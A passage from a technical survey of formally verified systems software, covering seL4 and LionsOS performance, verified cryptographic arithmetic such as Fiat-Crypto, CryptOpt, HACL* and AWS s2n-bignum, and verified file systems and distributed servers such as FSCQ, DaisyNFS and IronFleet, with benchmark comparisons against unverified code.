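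Multicore support is still the largest omission. In 2019, Heiser's table of planned proofs had only question marks for multicore on three of the four architectures. By July 2026, verification was under way. The plan is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Each copy can behave much like the verified single-core kernel, but applications have to do more of the work of sharing between cores.

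The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) announced a functional correctness proof for the mixed-criticality version on 64-bit RISC-V, with the 64-bit Arm proof still in progress. The proofs also exposed several of the problems that the release fixed. The mixed-criticality version can be slower at some tasks. On the RISC-V board in seL4's benchmarks, invoking a program's interrupt handler takes 3,631 cycles, compared with 988 in the standard version. On the Cortex-A57, the increase is smaller, from 884 to 1,021.

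The 481-microsecond limit is no longer guaranteed. It came from a tool that calculated the longest possible time for every kernel call. By about 2017, nobody maintained the tool, and the team had no reliable instruction timings for newer chips. A kernel with a correctness proof might still respond too late for use in an aircraft or a car.

Sillitoe and colleagues have rebuilt the analysis for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. To account for the processor's caches, their tool has to examine the same code separately for each chain of calls that leads to it, which turns about 3,200 blocks of code into 1.5 million. The first complete run gave about 21 million cycles for the slowest kernel call. This is a rough estimate because the tool used placeholder instruction timings. The team plans to derive real ones from the design of an open-source processor.

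### LionsOS against Linux

A microkernel provides no files or network connections, so seL4's users have to add the rest of an operating system. Heiser and colleagues built LionsOS to supply it for embedded systems, such as those in cars, aircraft and medical devices. Earlier experience suggested that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, verifying a system as ten equal, separate parts would take a tenth of the work of verifying it whole. They therefore built LionsOS from many small programs, which seL4 isolates from one another.

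In LionsOS, the network driver only operates the card and does not read the contents of packets. Other programs share the card among applications and copy incoming data to the right one. The driver for one Arm chip, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. However, each packet has to pass through several programs, the arrangement that made early microkernels slow.

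To measure the cost, the team had another computer send packets, which the system under test returned as fast as it could. On one core of an Arm board, LionsOS handled the full 1 gigabit per second with about a third of the core idle. Linux used the whole core at about 500 megabits per second. Round trips took a tenth to a third as long on LionsOS. On an Intel machine with a 10-gigabit connection, LionsOS again handled the full load on one core, while Linux reached its limit at about 4 gigabits per second.

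The team then tested how much of this was due to seL4's fast messages. They added delays to every system call to imitate the message speeds that Mi and colleagues had measured on other kernels. LionsOS still carried the full 10 gigabits with Fiasco.OC's delays, and just managed it with Zircon's. Subtracting all message time made little difference, because under heavy load each program handles up to two dozen packets before passing control on, so messages are a small part of the work. LionsOS's advantage over Linux in this test therefore came mainly from its simpler design, and differences in message speed matter less for a whole system than seL4's publicity implies.

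Linux does far more than LionsOS, whose developers write a separate policy for each use instead of one general policy. On the Intel machine, splitting the Linux test program in two almost doubled Linux's multicore throughput, but LionsOS's was still higher. Linux was faster at opening and reading more than five small files, because it caches directory contents and LionsOS doesn't. LionsOS's developers produced all these figures, and they chose to test networking because they expected it to strain their design the most.

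LionsOS is also not yet a verified operating system. The team used a model checker to prove that its programs cannot deadlock while signalling to each other, but left proving the code correct for later. The multicore tests ran on a version of seL4 that has no complete proof. The results do show that dividing a system into small parts for the sake of future proofs need not make it slower than Linux.

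### Drivers in Pancake

Proofs about these small programs would again cover only the source code unless someone also verified the compiler or checked its output. In *Evaluating Programming Languages for Verified LionsOS Components*, Shen (2025) considers seL4's binary check too fragile and laborious to be the best solution. He tested Pancake, a simple language for drivers and similar code, whose verified compiler reuses the later stages of CakeML's. He rewrote more than 20 LionsOS components in Pancake, totalling over 5,500 lines, including drivers and the library that connects each component to seL4.

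Pancake's compiler did little optimisation, so Shen optimised some of the code by hand. He inlined small functions, unrolled loops, and kept the values of frequently used global variables in local variables to avoid repeated memory accesses. In the library, he replaced a step-by-step search for waiting notifications with operations on whole groups of bits. The optimised components had an overhead of 10% to 15% compared with C compiled by Clang.

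The language also made programming more awkward. Shen had to replace C's structures with separate variables or numbered positions in an array, and approximate some divisions when converting clock ticks into time. Early error messages did not include the line number of the mistake.

An overhead of this size may hardly matter on a machine with spare capacity. LionsOS used about 64% of one core to fill the 1-gigabit connection in its Arm test. If Pancake added 15% to that work, the load would rise to about 74% and the throughput would stay the same. Shen's components do not have correctness proofs yet, so the 10% to 15% is the overhead of the language and its verified compiler, and excludes the effect of any changes the proofs may require.

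## Verified cryptography, 2015 to 2026

An overhead of 10% to 15%, like that of Shen's Pancake drivers, can keep a cryptographic routine out of use. Browsers and servers run such routines for every secure connection, and programmers have spent decades tuning them by hand, often in assembly. A verified routine therefore competes with some of the most heavily optimised code. However, cryptographic routines are much easier to verify than kernels or compilers.

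### Short programs with exact specifications

Most secure web connections begin with elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. It spends most of its time on arithmetic modulo a large prime. The specification of a multiplication is one line stating that the output equals the product of the inputs modulo the prime. The code is typically about fifty to a thousand instructions long and has no branches, because a branch that depended on a secret key could reveal the key through the program's running time. A proof can therefore follow a single path through the code.

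Compilers do badly on such code. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues) explains that compilers often concentrate on improving control flow, and this code has hardly any. Experts therefore write it by hand, and they make mistakes. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues searched bug trackers and other sources for errors in optimised cryptographic code and stopped after finding 26. In one program, one of 16,184 repetitive lines added a carry to the wrong variable. One bug in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, would affect at most about one random test in 54 million.

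Some sums in another OpenSSL routine could overflow, although comments in the code said they could not. The programmer who wrote the code replied "Got math wrong :-(" and attached a fix, which was also wrong. A later version passed about six billion random tests.

### Arithmetic from a proved template

Ordinary processor instructions handle at most 64 bits at a time, so a program has to store a 255-bit number in several pieces, called limbs. Programmers choose the limbs to suit the prime. The method is easiest to follow with a small prime such as 127, which is 2⁷ − 1. Store each number as x₀ + 16x₁, with four bits in x₀ and three in x₁. Multiplying s by t gives:

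s × t = s₀t₀ + 16(s₀t₁ + s₁t₀) + 256s₁t₁

Since 128 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 127, the program can replace 256 with 2:

s × t ≡ (s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₁) + 16(s₀t₁ + s₁t₀) (mod 127)

For 100 × 90, the limbs are 4 and 6 for the first number and 10 and 5 for the second. The formula gives 100 + 16 × 80. Both limbs are too large, so the program has to carry. The first limb, 100, is 4 + 16 × 6, so it keeps the 4 and passes 6 to the second limb, which becomes 86. Since 86 is 6 + 8 × 10, the second limb keeps the 6. Each 8 in that limb stands for 128, which counts as 1 because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 127, so the program adds the 10 to the first limb. The result is 14 + 16 × 6 = 110, the remainder when 9,000 is divided by 127. The program needed only multiplications, additions and shifts to compute it.

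Curve25519, one of the two most common curves on the web, uses the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Fast programs store numbers modulo this prime as five 51-bit limbs on 64-bit processors, or as ten limbs that alternate between 26 and 25 bits on 32-bit processors. Programmers used to write and verify each version separately. In one earlier project, multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many assertions as multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1 with the same algorithm.

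Erbsen and colleagues instead wrote the algorithm once, as a template in Rocq. Their tool, Fiat-Crypto, represents a number as a list of (weight, value) pairs. In the example above, 100 is the list (1, 4), (16, 6). To multiply two numbers, the template multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other. Proving that this gives the right product takes a few lines, as does proving the rule for replacing large weights.

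Given a prime and a choice of limbs, Fiat-Crypto precomputes everything that doesn't depend on the input values. This removes the lists and weights and leaves a sequence of multiplications and additions much like the one an expert would write. A verified final step calculates the range of each variable and gives it the smallest machine size that fits. The OpenSSL programmers had made a mistake doing this kind of calculation by hand. In the example, s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₁ can reach 323, so it needs more than 8 bits, whereas s₀t₁ + s₁t₀ never exceeds 210 and fits in 8.

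Erbsen and colleagues timed a complete Curve25519 key calculation on an Intel Broadwell processor:

| Implementation | Cycles | Gap to the fastest assembly |
|---|---|---|
| amd64-64, hand-written assembly | 151,586 | baseline |
| Fiat-Crypto with one extra optimisation | 152,195 | 0.4% |
| sandy2x, hand-written assembly | 154,313 | 1.8% |
| HACL*, another verified library | 154,982 | 2.2% |
| donna64, hand-written C | 168,502 | 11.2% |
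| Fiat-Crypto, standard output | 174,637 | 15.2% |

The extra optimisation replaces 19 × (a × b) with (19 × a) × b, which avoids a slow 128-bit multiplication, and a Rocq proof shows that the two are equal. Erbsen and colleagues warned that a trivial change of compiler or processor might reorder the five fastest entries. The baseline was also partly verified, because other researchers had already verified the arithmetic in amd64-64.

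The other common curve, P-256, was harder because its prime suits limbs that use all 64 bits, so the program has to handle a carry after almost every addition. An earlier verified version, by the forerunner of HACL*, had an overhead of more than 100 times. Fiat-Crypto took 1,143 cycles to add two points on the curve, about the same as OpenSSL's C code. That was 76% more than OpenSSL's hand-written assembly, which took about 650 cycles, and 108% more than a newer version of the assembly, which took about 550.

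Much of this gap came from C compilers, which handle carries poorly. Fiat-Crypto reached 1,143 cycles only with Intel's compiler, and the same code took more than 1,800 with GCC or Clang. When the team first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC had miscompiled it, and Clang crashed while compiling it.

### A random search for faster assembly

CryptOpt, published in 2023, replaces the C compiler with a random search. It starts with any correct assembly version of a Fiat-Crypto routine and repeatedly makes a small change, moving an instruction or replacing it with an equivalent one. On newer x86 processors, for example, it can replace one addition instruction with another that keeps its carry in a different place, so that the program can work on two long sums at once. After each change, CryptOpt times the old and new versions on the actual processor and keeps the faster one.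 It makes 1,000 changes to each of 20 starting versions, then another 180,000 to the most promising one.

The search needs no proof because a checker, proved correct in Rocq, compares the final assembly with the original routine. The checker runs both with symbols in place of numbers and rewrites every result in a standard form, so that a + b and b + a become the same expression. If the outputs match, the programs are equivalent. seL4's developers used this technique, called translation validation, for their kernel, but it is far easier here because the code has no loops. Checking a Curve25519 multiplication takes about 0.3 seconds.

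CryptOpt's project page gives averages over several processors. Its P-256 multiplication was 1.7 times as fast as Fiat-Crypto's C code compiled with Clang and 2.6 times as fast as the same code compiled with GCC. For Curve25519, it was 1.25 times as fast as the Clang version and 1.16 times as fast as the GCC version. On two curves with long routines, its multiplication was 2% to 3% slower than the GCC version. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that a single small change has too little effect on a long routine for the search to measure.

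CryptOpt's arithmetic was also tested in complete calculations on ten AMD and Intel processors. A set of Curve25519 operations averaged 461,000 cycles with it, 1.3% more than the 455,000 for OpenSSL's assembly. On secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, CryptOpt's verified arithmetic averaged 527,000 cycles, slightly faster than the Bitcoin library's hand-written assembly (547,000) and its C code (530,000). In *fiat-crypto + CryptOpt tracking issue*, a discussion about the Bitcoin library, a contributor found that even Fiat-Crypto's C code beat the library's assembly at one of the tasks tested, on average over nine machines.

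The search did best on new hardware. *CryptOpt* (2022) reports the fastest known arithmetic for both curves on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors. Kuepper and colleagues expected hand-tuned code to overtake CryptOpt's once programmers had adapted to the new chips, whereas CryptOpt can adapt by running the search again. They did not time complete P-256 calculations, so it is unclear how much the search would narrow Fiat-Crypto's performance gap on that curve.

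### HACL*, EverCrypt and Jasmin

HACL*, a library first published in 2017, has all the ciphers, hash functions, signatures and other cryptographic functions needed for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Its programmers write each algorithm in a restricted part of the language F*, prove it correct with the help of an automatic solver, and translate it into C. In the Broadwell test of 2019, this C code was 2.2% slower than the best assembly.

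EverCrypt combines code of this kind with verified assembly written using a tool called Vale. It includes several versions of many algorithms, each suited to different processors. Its assembly for Curve25519 interleaves two multiplications to keep more of the processor busy. In Kuepper and colleagues' tests, it averaged 452,000 cycles, the lowest of the 11 implementations and just ahead of OpenSSL's 455,000. A difference of less than 1% hardly matters in practice, so the verified code was about as fast as the best hand-written code in these tests.

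In Jasmin, programmers choose the individual instructions, as in assembly, but write loops and functions much as in C. A verified compiler then turns the program into machine-level code. Because the programmer has made most of the decisions that affect speed, the compiler needs few of the complex optimisations that are hard to verify in CompCert. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting code as competitive in *Certified Compilation for Cryptography*, though all five had helped to create Jasmin.

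### Amazon's proofs of assembly code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) started s2n-bignum in 2018 as a collection of assembly routines, each written for a particular type of processor and proved correct. AWS uses them in its general cryptographic library, AWS-LC. *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS* (Kostic, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes AWS-LC as an offshoot of Google's library BoringSSL.

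Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* gives the specification of a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. The precondition is that the routine's machine code is in memory and the numbers a and b are at two given addresses. The postcondition is that a third address holds a × b. The routine must not change anything else, except registers that any function may overwrite.

To prove this, engineers use the proof assistant HOL Light to execute the instructions symbolically, according to a formal model of the processor. This leaves a purely mathematical statement, which they then prove in HOL Light. In longer routines they add assertions at intermediate points and prove the code one section at a time. The theorem covers the machine code itself, so no compiler has to be trusted.

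AWS applied this method to RSA, an older system that many websites use for signatures, on its own Graviton2 processor. Graviton2 can do about ten 64-bit additions in the time of one full multiplication. The engineers therefore used Karatsuba's method, which trades multiplications for additions. Splitting two numbers into halves a, b and c, d normally means calculating four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. But the program needs only the sum of the middle two, and

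ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

so three multiplications are enough. The engineers also moved some multiplications to the processor's vector units, which can work in parallel with the ordinary ones, and rewrote a table lookup.

| RSA key length | Signatures per second before | After | Change in time per signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 299 | 541 | −45% |
| 3,072 bits | 95 | 127 | −25% |
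| 4,096 bits | 42 | 81 | −48% |

The baseline was AWS-LC's previous code, which nobody had tuned this closely for Graviton2, so these figures don't show that AWS's verified code is faster than the best possible unverified code. Slides from AWS (2024) report a similar improvement for Curve25519, from 6,497 to 12,868 multiplications per second.

### How a proof helps with optimisation

The same RSA instructions would run just as fast without a proof, but the proof made them less risky to use. In its slides, AWS calls the result "fearless performance optimization". For example, the assembly for AES-XTS, a method of encrypting data, processes five blocks at a time and has special cases for incomplete blocks. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes this code as too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. Without a proof, a cautious company might well have kept a simpler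 and slower version.

AWS's *An unexpected discovery* says that over ten years verified code has often turned out faster than the code it replaced. It attributes this to engineers fixing bugs that a proof exposes, which often speeds up the code, and to their being more willing to try further optimisations when they have a proof. Both explanations are plausible, but engineers who rewrite old code for a new processor usually make it faster even without proofs. AWS has not published a comparison with an equally skilled team that optimised the same routine without proofs.

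The BoringSSL developers' experience is better evidence, because they had no stake in Fiat-Crypto. Lookup tables could speed up some operations in their 64-bit Curve25519 assembly, but they had not thought it worthwhile to modify the code and review the changes. Once they had Fiat-Crypto, they used it to generate new C code and added the tables without consulting the tool's creators. The new version was more than twice as fast as the old assembly. The speed-up came from the tables, which the developers wrote by hand and did not verify, but the generated arithmetic had made the change easy enough to attempt.

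The need for a proof can also delay an optimisation. AWS tried SLOTHY, a tool that automatically rearranges instructions to suit a processor. For 3,072-bit RSA keys, it raised throughput by 46% over the old code, compared with 33.5% for the version arranged by hand. AWS did not adopt the faster version at the time because its engineers found the rearranged code hard to verify. Customers therefore got about 9% less throughput than with the fastest code AWS had, a rare direct measurement of the throughput lost while waiting for a proof.

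Each version for a different processor also needs its own proof. AWS's *s2n-bignum* offers two versions of its Curve25519 routine. The second is faster on one recent Arm chip (19.3 microseconds, against 26.7 for the first), but the first is faster on a typical x86 chip (30.1 microseconds, against 38.1 for the second). A team that could verify only one version would lose at least a fifth of the speed on one of these chips.

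### CompCert and special instructions

The tools described so far were all made for cryptography, but a general verified compiler is another option. In 2015, Beringer and colleagues proved that HMAC, a method of detecting altered messages, is secure and that a C program implements it correctly. They then used CompCert's theorem to extend these results to the compiled code.

Almeida and colleagues measured the slowdown from this approach on an Intel Core i7-4600U, using SUPERCOP, a collection of more than 2,000 cryptographic programs. For each algorithm, they compared the fastest CompCert-compiled version with the fastest version from any source, including hand-written assembly. On average, code compiled with CompCert 2.2 took 21 times as long to run, and code compiled with CompCert 3.0 took 16 times as long.

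Weak optimisation explains only part of this. CompCert also did not support intrinsics, which look like function calls but which the compiler turns into single instructions. C programmers use them to request Intel's special instructions for the AES cipher and for operating on several numbers at once. CompCert therefore had to compile slower programs that did without them, and in one case the run-time ratio reached about 700.

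The team wrote or changed about 6,300 lines of code and proof to add intrinsics to CompCert 2.2. The extended theorem guarantees that the compiled program uses each special instruction with the same meaning as the source, but does not specify what the instruction does. The average running time fell but was still 4.8 times the best available time. The variant targeted only 32-bit x86 code and did not support the newest vector instructions.

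A few extreme cases dominate these averages. With the new variant, stream ciphers took 1.9 times as long, and combined encryption and authentication took more than 5 times as long. When Almeida and colleagues averaged over types of operation instead of individual algorithms, code compiled with the unmodified CompCert 3.0 took 2.6 times as long. That slowdown is still far worse than those of Fiat-Crypto or HACL*, whose developers needed to make only a narrow class of programs fast.

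### Adoption

Google put Fiat-Crypto's Curve25519 code into Chrome 64 and its P-256 code into Chrome 65. By 2019, according to Erbsen and colleagues, about half of the secure connections that web browsers opened worldwide used this code. By 2023 all the major browsers contained arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto. Mozilla ships code from HACL* and EverCrypt in Firefox, and Microsoft and Linux use it too. CryptOpt's assembly for Curve25519 has also gone into BoringSSL.

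Verified cryptography has spread much further than verified kernels and compilers. A cryptographic routine is easier to adopt because it can replace an old one without any change to the programs that call it. Users notice little or no difference in features, but some gaps remain inside the libraries. When BoringSSL adopted Fiat-Crypto's P-256 code, it kept OpenSSL's faster assembly as an option for servers where speed was critical and engineers could patch new bugs quickly.

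### Timing leaks

A correct program can still leak a secret key. If its branches or the memory addresses it reads depend on the key, an attacker may be able to recover the key by timing the program.

The s2n-bignum proofs that Amazon Science describes do not cover timing. Amazon's engineers instead avoid branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, along with instructions such as division whose duration varies. They also time the code on very different inputs and look for patterns. Fiat-Crypto's arithmetic has no branches, but its users rely on the C compiler not to add any. Microsoft's 2015 compiler introduced variable timing into a version of curve25519-donna, a hand-written program whose source followed the usual precautions, and researchers attacked the compiled code.

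Proofs can also cover this property. HACL* gives secret data special types that prevent a program from using it in unsafe ways. Almeida and colleagues check the program after the compiler has made most of its changes. Their tool labels every register and memory location as secret or public. For example, it labels a sum secret if either input is secret. The tool rejects the program if a branch or a memory address depends on anything secret. Jasmin's compiler comes with a proof that compilation preserves these protections.

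Such precautions also seem to slow programs very little, since the fast programs in the Broadwell test all use them. But the proofs use a model in which an attacker learns only which instructions a program executes and which memory addresses it accesses. Spectre and similar attacks fall outside this model, so a program can pass these checks and still leak secrets.

### The code around the proof

EverCrypt has about 40,000 lines of verified source, whereas Firefox has about 20 million lines without such proofs. An attacker who takes over the rest of the browser may be able to undermine the cryptography without finding a bug in it. The proofs still remove a real risk, because many of the 26 bugs in Erbsen and colleagues' survey were in the kind of arithmetic code that Fiat-Crypto generates. The survey covered only optimised cryptographic code, so it does not measure the share of a browser's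 security holes that such proofs would prevent.

Errors can also enter when developers integrate verified code into other software. CryptOpt's assembly, for example, needed small manual changes before it could go into BoringSSL, which requires one register to have a particular use. The original proof does not cover the edited file unless someone reruns the checker.

Translation tools are another weak point. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verified parts of production cryptographic libraries by translating Rust code into Lean. Other researchers had found that Hax, one of the translators, does not always preserve the meaning of the Rust program, so a proof about the translation could be valid even though the original program is wrong. Klaus and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying only simple functions, which they believed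 were translated reliably.

### Post-quantum code

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Attackers can already record encrypted traffic to decrypt later, so companies have begun to switch to new algorithms. Amazon is verifying and optimising its post-quantum code together. Programmers have had much less time to hand-tune unverified implementations of these algorithms than they had for Curve25519, which may make it easier for verified versions to keep up.

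The new algorithms also have a shorter track record, so researchers want proofs that they are secure as well as proofs that programs implement them correctly. In 2023 Barbosa and colleagues had to fix the security argument for Dilithium, a post-quantum signature scheme, while turning it into a machine-checked proof. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) addresses whether compiling an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on keys, preserves its security against an attacker who can submit their own messages for decryption.

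## File systems, servers and multicore kernels, 2014 to 2026

File systems and servers run for months, handle requests from many programs at once, and store data that has to survive a power cut, whereas a cryptographic routine runs for a few microseconds and only returns a result. Researchers have built several generations of verified file systems and servers since 2014, and comparing them can show which changes made them faster.

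### Interleaving threads and sudden crashes

Suppose two threads each need a free block on a disk. Each thread reads the list of free blocks, then writes to the list to mark the first free block as taken. If thread A finishes before thread B starts, A gets block 7 and B gets block 8. But if B reads the list between A's read and A's write, both threads take block 7, and one file overwrites the other. Both threads take the same block in four of the six possible orders of these reads and writes. A tester may never see the fault, because the time between the read and the write is so short.

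Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.5 trillion. Programmers usually prevent the fault with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If every thread takes the lock before reading the list and releases it after writing, a proof can treat the two steps as one. One lock for the whole system makes the proof almost as easy as for one thread, but the other threads have to wait. Many small locks let more threads work at once, but the proof must show that each thread always holds the right ones.

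Crashes cause a similar problem. Moving a file between directories changes at least two blocks, and if the power fails between the two writes, the file may end up in both directories or in neither. Disks also reorder writes unless the system issues a sync, a command to finish all earlier writes before continuing. After a crash, any subset of the writes since the last sync may have reached the disk. FSCQ's developers, who built a verified file system, ran a short script that created, moved and deleted a few files, and counted 320 states a crash could have left the disk in.

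Both problems are worse when a system has more data that can change. Every file system operation has to preserve invariants across the whole disk, such as that no block belongs to two files, even if a crash interrupts the operation.

### FSCQ and deferred writes

In 2015, researchers at MIT published FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from a crash at any moment. For each operation, FSCQ copies all the changed blocks to a write-ahead log in a reserved area of the disk, writes one more block to mark the log as complete, and only then updates the blocks in their normal places. After a crash, the recovery code repeats the updates if the log is complete and ignores the log if it isn't, so every operation happens entirely or not at all. In a test, recovery turned 320 possible crash states into 10, all of them acceptable.

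FSCQ needed four syncs per operation, whereas ext4, a standard Linux file system, needed two. Delivering an email took ten operations, and each sync took about 2.8 milliseconds on the test disk, so FSCQ spent about 112 of its 118 milliseconds per email waiting for syncs. With settings that gave the same guarantee, ext4 took 64 milliseconds, so FSCQ took 84% longer. The file system of xv6, a small teaching system with a design like FSCQ's, took 103 milliseconds, so FSCQ took only 15% longer than that. Most of the 15% came from the programming language. The team wrote FSCQ in Rocq and translated it into Haskell, and the result used about four times as much processor time as xv6's C code.

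Most of the 84% thus came from a simple log design that an unverified system shared. FSCQ's specification was also unusually strict, requiring each system call to write its changes to disk before returning. Most file systems, including ext4 with its usual settings, keep recent changes in memory and write them later, unless a program calls fsync to force an immediate write.

In *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification*, Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017) presented DFSCQ, a successor that also defers its writes. It collects operations in memory and writes them to the log together, so a block that changes ten times may go to the disk only once. File contents can bypass the log, which avoids writing them twice. To define exactly what a crash may destroy, the specification treats the directory tree as a sequence of versions, one after each operation. A crash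 may take the system back to an earlier version, but not to one from before the last fsync.

DFSCQ was about as fast as ext4 on a hard disk and on a cheap solid-state disk, and faster in a few tests. On a faster solid-state disk it fell behind ext4, because the disk was no longer slow enough to hide the slowness of DFSCQ's Haskell code. In 2014, ext4's developers had to forbid one combination of optimisations, which made ext4 slower, because a crash could expose the contents of deleted files. DFSCQ's proof ruled out this kind of bug. Like FSCQ, DFSCQ could run only one operation at a time.

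### Cogent and the cost of copying

The group behind seL4 designed a language, Cogent, to be as easy to reason about as Haskell without the constant copying of data that slows Haskell down. Cogent's linear types require a program to use each mutable value exactly once. When a function updates a directory entry, no other code can still be using the old version, so the compiled code can overwrite it instead of copying it. The compiler translates Cogent into C and generates a proof that the C code matches the Cogent code, so people only have to prove the Cogent code correct.

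The group wrote two file systems in Cogent, a version of Linux's older ext2 without symbolic links or access-control lists, and BilbyFS, a new file system for flash memory. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), both had about the same throughput as file systems written by hand in C, but about twice the processor load. Much of the extra load came from needlessly copying data structures between functions. The group had expected the C compiler to remove these copies.

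The group proved only two of BilbyFS's functions correct. The 500 lines of code behind them needed 7,500 lines of proof, or 15 per line of code. The work took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, microkerneldude warns that these were small pieces of code and that a complete file system would probably have narrowed the difference.

### Finer locks in DaisyNFS

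DaisyNFS is a file server that handles many requests at once. *Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2022) confines the difficult reasoning about concurrency and crashes to one layer. Every request runs as a transaction, which locks each piece of disk data when it first uses it and keeps all its locks until it finishes. A proof in Rocq shows that the transactions have the same effect as if they had run one after another, and that a crash never leaves a transaction half done.

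The team could therefore write the rest of the server in Dafny, a language whose automatic prover handles only single-threaded code. The concurrent layers needed about 20 lines of proof per line of code, the Dafny part about 2, and the system as a whole about 8. One person wrote and verified the first working version of the Dafny part in three months.

Locking each file separately can cause a deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock the other needs. DaisyNFS avoids this by locking files in numerical order. Renaming complicates this, because the server has to lock the two directories before it can look up the files inside them, and those files may have lower numbers. In that case the server abandons the transaction, locks everything again in the right order, and checks that nobody has renamed the files in the meantime. The team did not prove that this always prevents deadlock.

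The team compared DaisyNFS with Linux's own file server running on ext4, set to give the same guarantee after a crash. DaisyNFS reached about 90% of Linux's throughput on many tests, but only 60% on a test that repeatedly created and deleted small files, which means each file took 67% longer. In that test, DaisyNFS made more separate disk requests, and they were less sequential. Its throughput rose as clients were added, up to about 60% of Linux's peak. When the team replaced its small locks with one global lock, the server was slightly faster in tests without concurrency, but adding clients no longer increased throughput.

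DaisyNFS also avoided the kind of slow code that had limited DFSCQ's performance. Dafny's integers have no size limit, and its built-in lists cannot change, so the Go code that Dafny generates from them is slow. The developers instead used 64-bit integers, which they proved never overflow, and modified byte arrays in place.

A colleague who tested the finished server found 11 bugs. Six were in unverified code, such as the part that decodes network messages. The other five were mistakes or omissions in the specification, two of which came from gaps in the official standard for such servers.

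### IronFleet and services spread over many machines

A service that runs on several machines has all the problems that threads cause, and its messages can also arrive late, twice or not at all. Microsoft researchers used Dafny in 2014 for Ironclad, a set of secure server applications with 4.8 lines of proof per line of code. In 2015 they followed it with IronFleet, two distributed services. One keeps identical copies of a program's state on several machines so that the program survives failures, and the other is a key-value store, a simple database that looks up values by name.

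Dafny cannot reason about several machines at once, so the team required each machine to handle an event by first receiving messages, then computing, then sending messages. Other machines cannot affect the computation once the messages have been received, and they cannot see its results until the machine sends them. The proof can therefore reorder the steps of any real execution, without changing the outcome, so that each event runs without interruption. DaisyNFS gets the same benefit from its locks, which allow reads and writes in any order.

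IronFleet's replication service reached a peak throughput within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified one written in Go. The paper describes the project's key-value store as competitive with Redis, a popular unverified store. IronFleet also includes proofs that the services eventually answer requests, which few projects attempt. The project required about 3.7 person-years of work and 8 lines of proof per line of code.

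The key-value store has since moved to Verus, the tool for verifying Rust programs. It is one of five systems in *Verus* (2024), which together have 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof, or about five lines of proof per line of code. Verus checked code 3 to 61 times as fast as earlier tools. Faster checking shortens a developer's wait after each change but doesn't affect the speed of the finished program. Rust has one advantage at run time because it needs no garbage collector, the background routine that finds and reclaims unused memory in languages such as Go and Java.

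### Verified services in production

Microsoft's EverParse takes a description of a message format and generates C code that reads such messages, along with a proof that the code is safe and accepts only valid ones. Microsoft uses it in the virtual switch that carries network traffic between virtual machines in its Azure cloud. The proof covers an attack in which a malicious virtual machine changes a message after the switch has checked its length but before it reads the contents. The generated code prevents this by never reading the same byte twice. It added about 2% or less to processing, and parsing is such a small part of a network's work that customers would hardly notice even a larger overhead.

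Amazon replaced a much larger component, the authorisation engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion times a second. The engine follows a simple rule, accepting a request only if at least one matching policy allows it and none denies it. The old engine was written in Java and more than ten years old, and engineers had become reluctant to change it. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that they considered verifying the Java code directly but found that the available tools handled it poorly, so they wrote a new engine in Dafny.

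The team could not predict how fast the Java generated by Dafny would be, so they built their own compiler. It translates Dafny into Java almost line by line, which preserves optimisations made in the source and lets other engineers review the output. This compiler has no correctness proof. The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and about five times as many lines of specification and proof. The project took four years, divided about equally between writing and proving the engine, building the compiler, and testing.

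Amazon had to test the new engine against the old one because the two had to match exactly, and nobody had written down everything the old one did. Amazon ran both on real requests throughout 2023 and found rare cases where the specification was wrong. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024.

Chakarov and colleagues found the new engine three times as fast as its predecessor. AWS (2024), in a summary of a conference talk, gives a 65% performance improvement. The two figures agree if AWS means 65% less time per decision, since an engine three times as fast takes 67% less time. AWS elsewhere calls the engine "50% faster than its predecessor", which is hard to reconcile with either figure and may refer to another version or workload. The engineers gained the speed by improving string matching and removing needless memory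 allocation and repeated calculations, and they reran the proofs after each change.

### CertiKOS, SeKVM and a verified cloud hypervisor

In 2016, researchers at Yale published a proof of the CertiKOS kernel. Unlike seL4's proof, which covers a single core, it covers different cores running different parts of the kernel at the same time, using fine-grained locks. The team divided the kernel into layers and proved each one using only the specification of the layer below. Once they had proved that a lock works, for instance, they could treat any code holding it as a single step in the layers above. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Atmosphere* that CertiKOS took two person-years and 14.9 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 20 for seL4.

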